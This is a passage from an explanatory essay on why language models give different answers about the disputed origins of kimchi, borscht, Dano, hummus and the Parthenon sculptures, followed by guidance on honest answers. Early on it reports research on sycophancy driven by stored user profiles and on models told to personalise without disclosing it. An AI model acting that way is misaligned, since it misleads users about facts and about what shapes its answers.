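A chatbot with memory may have access to a user's nationality from earlier conversations. The developer's software can add a summary of past chats to the model's input, where it works much like the sentence about the law student. *Tailored to you* (2026) used such a summary in an experiment on personalised models, and instructed the models to tailor their replies to it without mentioning that they had it. A user in that setup could not tell that an answer about kimchi reflected something they wrote in an earlier chat.

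*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalisation, treats this as a form of sycophancy, in which stored information leads the model to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides the best available measurement. Placing a matched user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases in all 14 models. A long technical conversation lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The paper recommends that developers consider leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction, as questions about disputed origins often do.

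The form of a cue about the user can matter as much as its content. In an example from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a small Llama model gave contradictory answers to a survey question about confidence in elections when the user was a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia. The answer depended on whether a profile stated these details or the model had to infer them from earlier dialogue. The prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective, so this tests imitation more than honesty. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem for race and gender, using names, dialect, chat history and explicit descriptions as cues. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which includes tests on politicised factual questions, reports that the way people write can also be a cue.

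Answers to prompts that include "I'm from Serbia" may therefore be weak evidence of how a product answers when it stores the same fact in a profile. Apps may also pass the user's location to the model, but there seems to be no published test of how location affects answers about disputed heritage. Location is also a poor guide to nationality, since a user in Beijing may be a Korean student.

### The country where the model was built

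*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, by Sean Kim and Hyuhng Joon Kim, tries to separate the developer's influence from that of the question's language. It compares GPT-4 and four small open models trained mainly in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. "Model bias" means that an answer matches the model's main training language, and "inference bias" that it matches the language of the question.

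On 70 factual questions such as "What is your country's name?", the answers usually depended on the query language. When asked in English, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 gave answers that fitted the United States 56% of the time and China 9% of the time. Kim and Kim conclude that on disputed questions the model's training matters more than the query language, particularly for the Korean and Chinese models.

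One dispute is over whether the legacy of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korea or China. Each model answered four forms of the question in four languages, which gives 16 answers per model:

| Model | Main training language | Korea | China | No clear side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom 8B | Korean | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Chinese | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Rakuten 7B | Japanese | 5 | 1 | 10 |
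| Llama 3 8B | English | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | English | 11 | 1 | 4 |

The Korean model favoured Korea and the Chinese model, Qwen1.5, leaned towards China, as one would expect if the developer's country mattered. But GPT-4, an American model, favoured Korea even more than the Korean model did. Korea has the stronger historical case, so an answer of "Korea" may reflect historical information rather than national bias. Qwen1.5's answers are better evidence of such a bias, though Llama 3, also American, credited China almost as often.

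On this dispute, the split between Korea and China was almost the same whether the question was in Korean or Chinese. Across the five models, the Korean questions produced six answers for each side, and the Chinese questions produced six for Korea and seven for China. The English questions produced 14 for Korea and none for China. Qwen1.5 showed the same pattern more strongly, choosing China in all six of its Korean and Chinese answers that took a side, and Korea in five of the six in Japanese and English. So even this model's slant depended on the language of the question.

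The form of the question also mattered. When asked in Korean, Chinese or Japanese to judge as a historian, Llama 3 chose China, but when asked to choose between the two countries, it chose Korea. When an open question asked what the model thought of the dispute, 19 of the 20 answers took no clear side. Answers to ordinary, open questions would therefore be less partisan than the forced choices suggest.

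This is a very small study. Each entry is a single answer, the whole set of disputes has 64 questions, and four of the five models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, tiny by current standards. The country labels are also imprecise. Bllossom is Meta's Llama 3 with further training in Korean, so its label describes only the later part of its training. Gorovaia and colleagues cite work by Bladon and Bent that traces much of models' geopolitical bias to post-training, which would fit the difference between those two models.

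In larger studies, the developer's country had a limited effect on answers. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the results with the answers of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese, or telling them they were Chinese, reduced this only slightly. In the recipe experiment, no model defaulted to the language of its developer's country.

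The influence of the developer's country is more visible when the subject is that country's own conflicts. In *Poli-Bias*, the two Qwen models treated the two sides less evenly when one side was China, by 1.6 and 2.4 points on the 15-point scale compared with other conflicts. No other model showed an increase above 0.6, including MiniMax-M2.7, which also comes from a Chinese company. The scores measure how unevenly a model treats the two sides, not which side benefits, so they don't show that Qwen favours China.

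DeepSeek's answers about the Northeast Project favoured China in Chinese but not in Korean. On related questions about Goguryeo, Qwen1.5's answers favoured China in both languages. Two models from Chinese companies thus seem to have responded differently to the same change of language on the same dispute, though the questions were few and not identical.

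## Why do the answers shift?

Different shifts probably have different causes. The text that models learn from differs between languages, which may explain why Popov appears more often in Russian answers about the radio. Post-training seems to explain more of the slant towards a developer's country. When a product searches the web, the pages it finds can shift the answer further. A model may also fail to produce a fact in one language that it learned in another. No experiment has measured how much each cause contributes to answers about foods or festivals.

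### Text in each language

A model learns where a dish comes from largely through co-occurrence, which is when the names of the dish and a country appear in the same documents. If Russian-language pages about a soup usually mention Russia and Ukrainian-language pages usually mention Ukraine, a model will tend to answer "Russia" when asked in Russian and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian, even if every page is accurate.

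For each dish in BORSCH, Lavrouk and colleagues counted the documents in mC4, a public collection of web text, that mention both the dish and a true country of origin. Among documents that mention the dish and any country, they also calculated the share that mention a true origin. Models scored better on dishes with a higher count, but their scores rose more steeply with the share.

For example, one dish might appear with its true country in 1,000 documents and only with other countries in 9,000. Another might appear with its true country in 90 documents and only with other countries in 10. The first dish has far more correct documents, but they make up 10% of its total, compared with 90% for the second. On this evidence, a model will probably do better on the second dish, because a smaller share of its documents links it only to wrong countries.

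To find out why wrong countries appear, the researchers inspected 400 sentences in each of Russian, Ukrainian and English that mentioned a dish alongside a wrong country. Poor web scraping caused many of the Russian and Ukrainian cases but few of the English ones. For instance, a scraper that copies a page's navigation menu along with its article can put a dish next to unrelated countries. Other sentences contained a word with two meanings or mentioned a country for an unrelated reason. Sentences that gave a wrong origin were only one category among several, so much of the misleading text isn't propaganda or even a mistake about food.

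Mixed language adds to the problem. Many people in Ukraine combine Ukrainian and Russian in everyday speech and writing, a mix called *surzhyk*. In the Ukrainian part of mC4, 41% of mentions of BORSCH dishes used the Russian name, while only 17% of those in the Russian part used the Ukrainian name. The two names are often nearly identical, such as *pyrih* and *pirog* for a pie. When models answered in Ukrainian, they did worst on dishes for which the two spellings were about equally common. They did better when one spelling dominated, even if it was the Russian one. The pattern was clear for Qwen and weaker for Llama. A likely reason is that the evidence about a dish is split between two spellings. Korean and Chinese are too different for this to happen often, but it could affect Indonesian and Malay, which are similar enough that text in one can end up in a collection of the other.

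This analysis explains errors better than it explains the tilt between languages. It relates co-occurrence to accuracy, but it doesn't report whether dishes shared by Russia and Ukraine appear with Russia more often in Russian text than in Ukrainian text. That comparison would test the explanation directly. The text in mC4 also dates from 2019 and is only a proxy for Llama's and Qwen's training data, which their developers haven't published.

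### Does the amount of text matter?

The amount of text each language has about each claimant seems to explain little of the shift. *Same question, different history* tests this using the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each query language. Adding article size to the statistical model reduced the odds ratio for asking in the associated language only from 1.59 to 1.50. Article size had no clear effect of its own (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.37).

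This is evidence against the simplest version of the text explanation, but only weak evidence against the general idea. One encyclopedia article is a tiny part of what is written about a person in a language. Wikipedia's editors also translate articles from one edition to another, so its editions probably differ less than newspapers, forums and school websites do. Article length may also be the wrong measure, because a long English article about Popov could explain that most people credit Marconi, while a short Russian one could call Popov the inventor of radio in its first sentence. Given the BORSCH results, a better measure might be the share of Russian pages about the invention of radio that mention Popov, but nobody has published that count.

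Guey and colleagues also found that each additional official honour at home, such as a stamp, multiplied the language effect, measured in odds, by 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22). Over the full range from no honours to eight, that would make the effect about 2.3 times as large, though the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 times.

Government honours such as stamps can affect a chatbot only through what people write. Russia's annual Radio Day produces news stories, speeches and school lessons, many of which put Popov's name next to the word "radio". South Korea's annual Kimchi Day presumably does something similar for kimchi. But governments also tend to honour people who are already famous at home, so the honours may reflect fame rather than cause it. The pattern may also depend heavily on Popov. Honours can't be the whole explanation, since some claimants without honours also gained.

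Honours seem to matter most for claimants who aren't famous everywhere. In questions that named two claimants, Guey and colleagues measured how often the answer included each one. The rank correlation between this rate and honours was 0.25 across all claimants, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0.80 among the less dominant claimants. These correlations concern a claimant's overall visibility and don't measure how much the answer changes with the language.

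Counting the training text would give better evidence, but public collections usually sort documents by language, not country. Russian-language pages can come from Russia, Kazakhstan or Ukraine, and may describe the same soup differently. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to assign regions to about 26% of 30.9 billion documents from two large public collections. Even among the highest-confidence labels, only 41% matched the region declared in the page's code. Such labels could support only a rough comparison of Russian-language text from different countries.

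### Post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show which preferences that stage adds. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven small open models, four from Chinese developers, two from American developers and one from France's Mistral. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the countries' roles, so a model with no preference should favour each country equally often.

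The models answered "A" or "B", and the researchers turned the probabilities of these letters into log-odds. On this scale, 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results in English for the Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
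| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Qwen's pre-training text was mainly Chinese, according to Bladon and Bent, yet before post-training its score was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. After post-training, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, a shift that pre-training alone can't easily explain.

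Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. For the Western models, that direction was away from China, not towards their own country. Mistral's model, for example, still disfavoured France in English after post-training (−1.46). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. If each shift were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support (p = 0.032), but it still covers only seven models.

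A model may also have a preference before post-training that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" almost no probability, so its score means little. This is less of a worry for Qwen's base model, which put nearly all its probability on the two letters. The researchers also couldn't tell which step of post-training caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them. Training a model to be polite or to refuse certain requests could change its preferences between countries as a side effect.

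The language of the prompt mattered for some models. Mistral's score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two letters in English, compared with 60% in French. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China and two away from it, which could easily be chance.

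The base models were more consistent, with all seven moving towards China by 0.06 to 0.81 when the prompt was in Chinese. The scores for Mistral and GLM are doubtful, but the pattern holds without them. So there may be a small language effect before post-training begins, as the text explanation predicts. Writing the answer in Chinese can't have caused it, because the models only had to choose a letter.

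It is unclear how much of this carries over to heritage. The scenarios were hypothetical and gave both countries the same facts, so only a preference could decide the answer. Questions about kimchi have evidence that can outweigh a model's preference. When Bladon and Bent had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China about as often as the opposing countries, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China. Most answers about food are closer to this format than to a single-letter choice.

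Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so its preference doesn't depend on facts about real countries. A similar preference could affect a food question when there is little evidence. In the inventions study, however, the rate of erasure didn't follow the developer's region.

### Pages that a search returns

When a product searches the web before answering, the answer can be one-sided even if the model is unbiased. A question about kimchi in Korean will often bring up pages mostly by Korean writers, which the model then summarises. A search for *pao cai* in Chinese may instead return pages about Sichuan pickles, and a faithful summary would answer a different question.

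Returning pages in both languages doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to follow the page in the user's language. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, measured this with facts that editors had added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but not to the English versions. They gave models both articles. In one condition, only the non-English article contained the fact. In the other, they inserted a conflicting version into the English article, for example by changing TV Tokyo to Nippon TV.

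The articles stayed the same while the language of the question changed. The researchers used only facts from after each model's training cutoff, and dropped questions that the model could answer without the articles. For the Korean articles, these are the shares of answers that matched the Korean version:

| Model | Only the Korean article has the fact: asked in Korean | Asked in English | The articles conflict: asked in Korean | Asked in English |
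|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 98% | 73% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 98% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 89% | 83% | 15% |

The models could read the other language, since they used the Korean article to answer English questions when only that article contained the fact. When the articles conflicted, the models mostly followed the one in the question's language. Across all eight models, the average gap between the two query languages was 55.7 percentage points. That is far larger than the average language effect in the inventions study, although the two tests measure different things.

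The result held up in further checks. Swapping which article had the original fact reversed the gap. When both articles agreed, the gap nearly disappeared. For 100 of the questions, the researchers added four pages from a web search, two in each language, and GPT-5.5 still showed a 68-point gap.

In three open models, Ki and colleagues also found no significant difference in this preference between questions about the culture associated with the article's language and other questions. For example, Llama's gap for Korean was 51 points for culturally specific questions and 50 for the rest. Some other differences were as large as 26 points and still weren't significant, so the test could have missed a considerable effect. The test gives no reason to expect that heritage questions are exempt from the preference.

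The conflicts in this test were artificial. Nothing in the articles showed whether TV Tokyo or Nippon TV was right, and following the article in the user's language is an understandable way to break a tie. Real pages about borscht contain arguments and sources that might lead a model to weigh the pages differently. The main score also measures whether an answer matched one version, not whether it told the user that the articles disagreed.

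Search can't explain every shift, because the open models in the BORSCH experiment answered without search and still leaned towards the country of the query language.

### Facts that do not cross between languages

A model can also give a fact in one language and fail to give it in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) found this often in a test of 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. But when a model answers correctly in two languages, such a test can't show whether it learned the fact in one and transferred it to the other, because it may have read the fact in both.

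In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by changing the training text. They trained a small English model further on Persian, once with the full text and once without any sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested each version on picking the right answer from five similar options, such as five Iranian cities for a poet's birthplace.

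After training on the full Persian text, the model gave the right answer in Persian for 60% of the facts it got right in English. Removing the sentences about the subjects of those facts lowered this to 40%, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it. Guessing among five options would give 20%, but the original English model scored 28% without any Persian training, so 28% is the fairer baseline. Some knowledge therefore transferred from English to Persian, but most of it didn't.

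Facts about Persian subjects carried over between languages least often, at 25%, compared with 41.5% for subjects known around the world. The lower figure rests on only about 24 facts, because the model got so few of the Persian ones right in English. The likely reason is that Persian subjects are rare in the English text. A typical one appeared 284 times, while a typical general subject appeared about 196,000 times. Many regional dishes are probably in the same position, with a well-documented history in one language but few mentions in English.

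The experiment doesn't test whether a model that learned a fact in Persian uses it when answering in English, which is the direction that matters most for such dishes. It also used one pair of languages with different scripts, and a model with 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Studies of models' internal processing suggest that a model can lose a fact while putting it into words. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) finds that the main failure occurs when the model turns a concept shared across languages into words of the target language. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes related findings that the middle steps of recalling a fact resemble English and that the answer takes shape in later, language-specific layers (stages of processing). If this is right, a model could retrieve Popov's name internally and lose it only while forming an English answer. But this research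 mostly concerns facts with one correct answer, and choosing which of two claimants to mention may work differently.

Culture and language also seem to overlap inside models. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* compares which neurons, the small units that make up a model, become highly active when the same question is asked in Chinese and in English. The share that were active only in Chinese tended to be higher for questions about China than for questions about the United States. Asking about Chinese culture in Chinese may therefore draw on parts of the model that asking in English doesn't. This is a correlation, however, and *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) treats how models encode cultural knowledge as largely an open question.

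In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice with no cultural content and put them to five models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It mostly chose the culture associated with the original language, but it had to pick one of six, so it may have relied on small traces such as names. In a second test, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about each country varied with the query language, and adding random characters to the questions didn't produce similar variation.

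A model may treat a question in Korean as a hint that the conversation is about Korea. It probably learns this link from its training text, since people who write in Korean mostly write about Korean life. The effect of the question's language is therefore probably not wholly separate from the effect of the training text.

### What each cause implies for a remedy

If the training text is the main cause, adding more pages about a neglected claimant may do little. The BORSCH results suggest that removing misleading pairings would help more, starting with the scraping errors in Russian and Ukrainian. Developers could also add text in each language that discusses the rival claims together. Both changes affect pre-training, so they are slow and expensive.

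Post-training is easier to change. A developer could ask a model the same origin question in several languages and reward it for naming the same claimants in each. Some evidence suggests that this stage can alter differences between languages. Jain and Chopra compared two models built from versions of the same Mistral model. The one that an Indian company had adapted did better in Hindi, and the other did better in Chinese and Portuguese. Telling a model to be neutral is a weaker remedy. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be neutral, its preference for China fell by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other.

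For products that search, the obvious step is to search in the languages associated with all the main claimants. Since models favour pages in the user's language, the developer would also have to train or instruct the model to report disagreements between pages. Ki and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this preference in open models. Switching off eight attention heads, components that control which parts of the input a model uses, reduced a gap of about 60 points by only about 5. A small amount of extra training reduced it to less than 5 points. But that training rewarded the model for giving the original fact, so someone had to know which version was right. For borscht, the training would have to reward answers that report both claims, which nobody seems to have tested.

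Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* that the most promising ways to carry facts between languages were training on text that switches between languages and training that links words with the same meaning. These methods could bring Popov into English answers and lesser-known dishes into Russian ones. They could also spread a mistake from one language to all the others, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it called kimchi Chinese in every language.

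## What does an honest answer say?

Users need answers that are honest as well as consistent across languages. An honest answer to a contested origin question tells the user what the evidence supports, how strong that evidence is and who disagrees. For most foods and festivals, a model can do this in two to five sentences.

### How to compose an answer

This procedure works for most questions:

1. Decide which meaning of "origin" the user probably has in mind, and make that meaning clear in the answer.
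2. Start with what historians agree on, because many people read only the first sentence.
3. Give a date and the kind of evidence behind it, such as "an eighteenth-century recipe" instead of "ancient sources".
4. Attribute each claim to the people who make it.
5. If the evidence favours one side, say which.
6. Say what nobody knows.
7. Match the length to the question.

Suppose someone asks who invented hummus, the chickpea dip that Lebanese, Palestinians and Israelis all claim as a national dish. The user most likely wants to know where people first made it. Historians have proposed Egypt, Syria, Lebanon and Turkey, and the evidence is too thin to choose between them. The earliest known mention is in a thirteenth-century cookbook that scholars attribute to a Syrian historian, Ibn al-Adim, but this shows only that people were making the dish by then. Following the procedure, a model might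 answer:

> Nobody knows who first made hummus, but it comes from the eastern Mediterranean. The earliest known mention is in a thirteenth-century Syrian cookbook. Lebanese, Palestinians and Israelis all call it a national dish. Most Jewish immigrants from Europe first encountered it in the twentieth century, through local Arab cooking, but Jews in cities such as Aleppo had eaten it for much longer.

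The last sentence matters because "Israeli" can mean two things. Hummus is centuries older than the state of Israel, so it can't be an Israeli invention, but some Israeli families brought it with them to Israel.

Models often answer ambiguous questions without saying what they assumed. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 27 of these answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the gap, and about half were wrong. A question in Chinese about Dano has a similar gap, because the name can also refer to the Dragon Boat Festival. The model can usually pick the likelier meaning and briefly state that choice, without having to ask the user which one they mean.

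Stating what is unknown, as in "no recipe survives from before 1700", is more useful to a reader than a hedge such as "it may be quite old" or "possibly". In the same study, answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time and answers without one 40% of the time, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Leaving out the attribution can turn a true report into a false statement. In October 2025 the AI search of Naver, South Korea's largest portal, listed Dokdo as part of Japan's territory (Shin, 2025, *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?*). The source was the website of Japan's foreign ministry, so "Japan's government claims Dokdo" would have been accurate. The answer also mentioned a territorial dispute with South Korea, but this didn't correct the statement that Dokdo is Japan's.

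The right length depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a borscht recipe doesn't need a paragraph on the dish's history. But shorter answers are more likely to leave out a claimant. In *Same question, different history*, the odds of naming any given claimant rose by 27% for each standard deviation increase in answer length.

### Four kinds of dispute

What a good answer looks like depends on why people disagree.

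| Why people disagree | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence settles the matter, but a government or public objects | Whether the modern form of kimchi developed in Korea | Give the answer, then mention the objection briefly |
| The evidence is thin | Where people first made hummus or lavash | Say that nobody knows, and describe what evidence there is |
| The parties agree on the facts but mean different things by "origin" | Whether Dano is Chinese | Separate the meanings and answer for each |
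| The quarrel is about rights or values | Who should have the Parthenon sculptures | Give the facts and each side's best argument, without choosing between their values |

When the evidence settles a matter, a government's objection usually shouldn't make a model less confident. On one influential view in philosophy, you should become less confident when you learn that a "peer" disagrees, meaning someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. A government defending the national heritage is rarely a peer in this sense, because it would probably say the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

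The weight of a statement depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if the claim is false

A ministry might call a dish its country's own 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the ministry's statement should move someone from 50% confidence in the claim to about 51%. If a careful historian would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 4, and the historian's endorsement should move the same person from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model shouldn't settle a question by counting governments. It also shouldn't settle one by counting internet users who all learned the claim from the same textbook. A historian's rejection of their own country's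 claim is unusually good evidence against it.

When there is little evidence about where something originated, "probably several places" can be the best answer. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that several people often make the same scientific discovery independently, and independent invention is at least as likely for a flatbread.

### When the parties mean different things

Some arguments about origin are largely about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether they still disagree. For arguments about what something is, he suggests replacing the disputed word with two new ones, one for each meaning.

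When two people argue over whether kimchi comes from Korea, "kimchi" could mean the spicy cabbage dish that most people picture or any salted and fermented vegetable. Once they separate these meanings, they may agree that cooks in Korea developed the spicy cabbage dish and that the oldest surviving mention of salted and fermented vegetables is in a Chinese text. If so, their dispute was only about the word. But if one of them insists that Koreans were putting chilli in kimchi 2,000 years ago, they also disagree about a fact. A model can separate the meanings in the same way to find out which part of a dispute the evidence can settle.

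Declaring a heritage dispute over because it is merely verbal would usually be too hasty, although *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) observes that this would seem to be the right way to treat merely verbal disputes. Chalmers allows that words sometimes matter, as when a court decides what counts as murder or people argue over whether to call an act "torture". The word "kimchi" also carries national pride, and its meaning affects what a factory may print on a jar. Separating the meanings clears up the confusion, but people may still care about who gets the word, so a model should not tell a Korean user that the quarrel is "just semantics".

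### When the quarrel is about rights or values

Historical evidence alone cannot show who should have an ancient sculpture. On questions like this, a model can describe the arguments fairly without choosing between them, and some evidence suggests that people on both sides accept such answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 policy issues, including abortion and gun control. They define a neutral answer as one that earns equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible.

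One type of answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with people on the more liberal side. Answers that argued only for a person's own side scored about 0.75, and those that argued only for the opposing side scored below 0.5. Including both sides therefore lowered approval only slightly compared with arguing for the person's own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Greek and British readers may react differently to an answer about the Parthenon than Americans do to one about gun control.

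A model should state the facts plainly even when it declines to choose between values. For example, it should say that British troops looted thousands of artworks from Benin City, in present-day Nigeria, in 1897, even if it takes no position on which museums should return them.

### Kimchi and borscht

When a user asks where kimchi comes from, an overcautious model might answer:

> Both Korea and China claim kimchi, and its true origin remains a matter of debate.

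This treats a well-supported claim and a weak one as equals. A better answer would be:

> Kimchi is Korean. Koreans have fermented vegetables for centuries, and the spicy cabbage version developed in Korea after chilli arrived from the Americas, probably in the late sixteenth century. Some people in China claim kimchi as Chinese because earlier Chinese texts mention pickled vegetables, but those texts describe pickles in general.

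"Some people in China" is more accurate than "China", since a state-run newspaper and many internet users do not amount to an official position. "Kimchi is a 4,000-year-old Korean dish" names the right country but is still a poor answer. When answering in Chinese, the model should give the same answer and add a clause that distinguishes kimchi from Sichuan's *pao cai*.

For borscht, a model could give this erasure:

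> Borscht is a traditional Russian soup.

Replacing "Russian" with "Ukrainian" would bring this closer to the evidence, but it would still hide the fact that other peoples have a long history with the soup. A few more words are enough to include them:

Beetroot borscht probably developed in what is now Ukraine. Its name seems to come from an older sour soup made with hogweed, a wild plant, and nobody can trace that soup to a single modern nation. Russians, Poles and Ashkenazi Jews have also cooked borscht for generations, and Russia's government has promoted it as a Russian dish.

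"Probably" is useful here because it qualifies one specific claim, not the whole answer. The answer leaves out UNESCO's listing of Ukrainian borscht, which matters only if the user asks about it.

### Dano and the Dragon Boat Festival

The faulty answer here sounds reasonable and even informative:

> Dano is the Korean name for China's Dragon Boat Festival.

The names and dates do match, but the answer implies that Koreans celebrate the Chinese festival under another name, which is wrong. A better version separates the date from the customs:

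Dano is a Korean festival on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month, a date that people in China celebrated long before the earliest surviving Korean records. The two countries celebrate it differently. At the best-known Korean celebration, the Danoje in Gangneung, people honour local mountain deities and perform a masked drama, while people in China race dragon boats and eat rice dumplings.

Someone who believes the festival is Chinese and someone who believes it is Korean could both accept every sentence of this answer. They might still argue over whether a festival is defined mainly by its date or by its customs, but they would know that this is their disagreement.

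People also ask loaded versions of the question, such as "Why did Korea steal the Dragon Boat Festival?" The model should correct the premise first, since Korea's UNESCO listing covers only Gangneung's own festival.

### The Parthenon sculptures

Nobody disputes that the Parthenon sculptures come from Athens, only who owns them. A faulty answer moves from origin to ownership without an argument:

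> The Parthenon sculptures come from Greece, so they belong to Greece.

Museums everywhere own things from other countries, and most of them acquired at least some of these honestly. Where an object comes from is therefore a reason to ask how it left, but it doesn't settle who owns it. "The British Museum bought them, so they are British" has a similar gap, because a buyer's title can depend on whether the seller had a right to sell. This would be a better answer:

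> Athenian workshops carved the Parthenon sculptures, and about half of those that survive are now in the British Museum. The museum says Lord Elgin, a British ambassador, removed them legally in the early nineteenth century. Greece rejects this and wants them back permanently. The museum has proposed showing them alternately in London and Athens, but Greece refuses any loan that would require it to accept the museum's ownership. As of early November 2026, the two sides had not reached an agreement.

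Part of the disagreement is about whether Elgin had permission to remove the sculptures. Elgin was ambassador to the Ottoman Empire, which ruled Athens at the time. His side relied on an Ottoman letter, which survives only in an Italian translation. The letter allowed his workers to take away some pieces of stone with inscriptions or figures. Historians disagree about whether this covered sculptures still attached to the building. At a UNESCO meeting in 2024, a Turkish official said that Turkey knew of no document that made the removal legitimate. Parliament bought the sculptures from Elgin in 1816 and gave them to the museum.

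The other parts are legal and moral. Even if the letter permitted the removal, one can ask whether an empire that had conquered Greece could rightfully give away pieces of its monuments, and how much a wrong from two centuries ago should count today. The British side argues partly from the purpose of museums. George Osborne, who chairs the museum's trustees, said in October 2026 that the sculptures "came here legitimately" and that visitors in London can see objects from many civilisations next to each other, according to Harris (2026), *British Museum’s chair optimistic on possible alternating display of Parthenon Marbles*. Greece argues that the sculptures belong together, since they were made for one building and most of the others that survive are in Athens.

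The museum also says that the British Museum Act 1963 prevents it from returning the sculptures. Osborne accepts that Parliament could change the law. But iefimerida.gr's *Σύγκρουση στο βρετανικό κοινοβούλιο για τα Γλυπτά του Παρθενώνα* (2026), a Greek news report of 4 November, describes a House of Lords debate in which the government ruled out any change, although members of almost all parties called for a permanent return.

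Reports on the talks have differed. On 23 September, iefimerida.gr's *Telegraph* (2026) relayed a British newspaper's story that the talks had stalled over ownership, with no prospect of resuming. The next day, Παράθυρο's *Βρετανικό Μουσείο* (2026) reported that the museum was still willing to reach an agreement, and named ownership and the term "loan" as the main obstacles. In mid-October, Osborne said in Athens that he was optimistic and that both sides would have to compromise (Κομνηνού, *Βρετανικό Μουσείο*, 2026). He hopes for a deal within three years, before his term as chair ends. Harris, citing *The Telegraph*, notes that Greek officials called his proposal a "no-go".

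A model that relied on only one of these reports could tell a user that the talks had collapsed or that a deal was close, depending on which one it used. Negotiations can change within weeks, so a model should search for recent news and give the date of what it finds. If it can't search, it should give the date its information ends.

### Does naming a weak claim create false balance?

The first objection is that this approach gives weak claims a place they don't deserve. False balance means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists' well-meant habit of giving both sides. Giving both sides works for opinions but misleads people about facts anyone can check, such as whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii.

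The model can name a rival claim without treating it as equal, because the procedure requires the model to say which side the evidence favours. For example, it could say, "Some people in China claim kimchi, but the texts they cite describe pickles in general." If the model left out the Chinese claim, users who came across it later wouldn't know what was wrong with it.

This reply has a weakness, though, because mentioning a weak claim can help it even when the answer corrects it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research in which false statements swayed an audience even when accompanied by a fact-check. A reasonable compromise is to mention a weak claim only if a government, a major institution or many people make it, since users will probably encounter it anyway. This rule still favours claims with powerful or numerous supporters.

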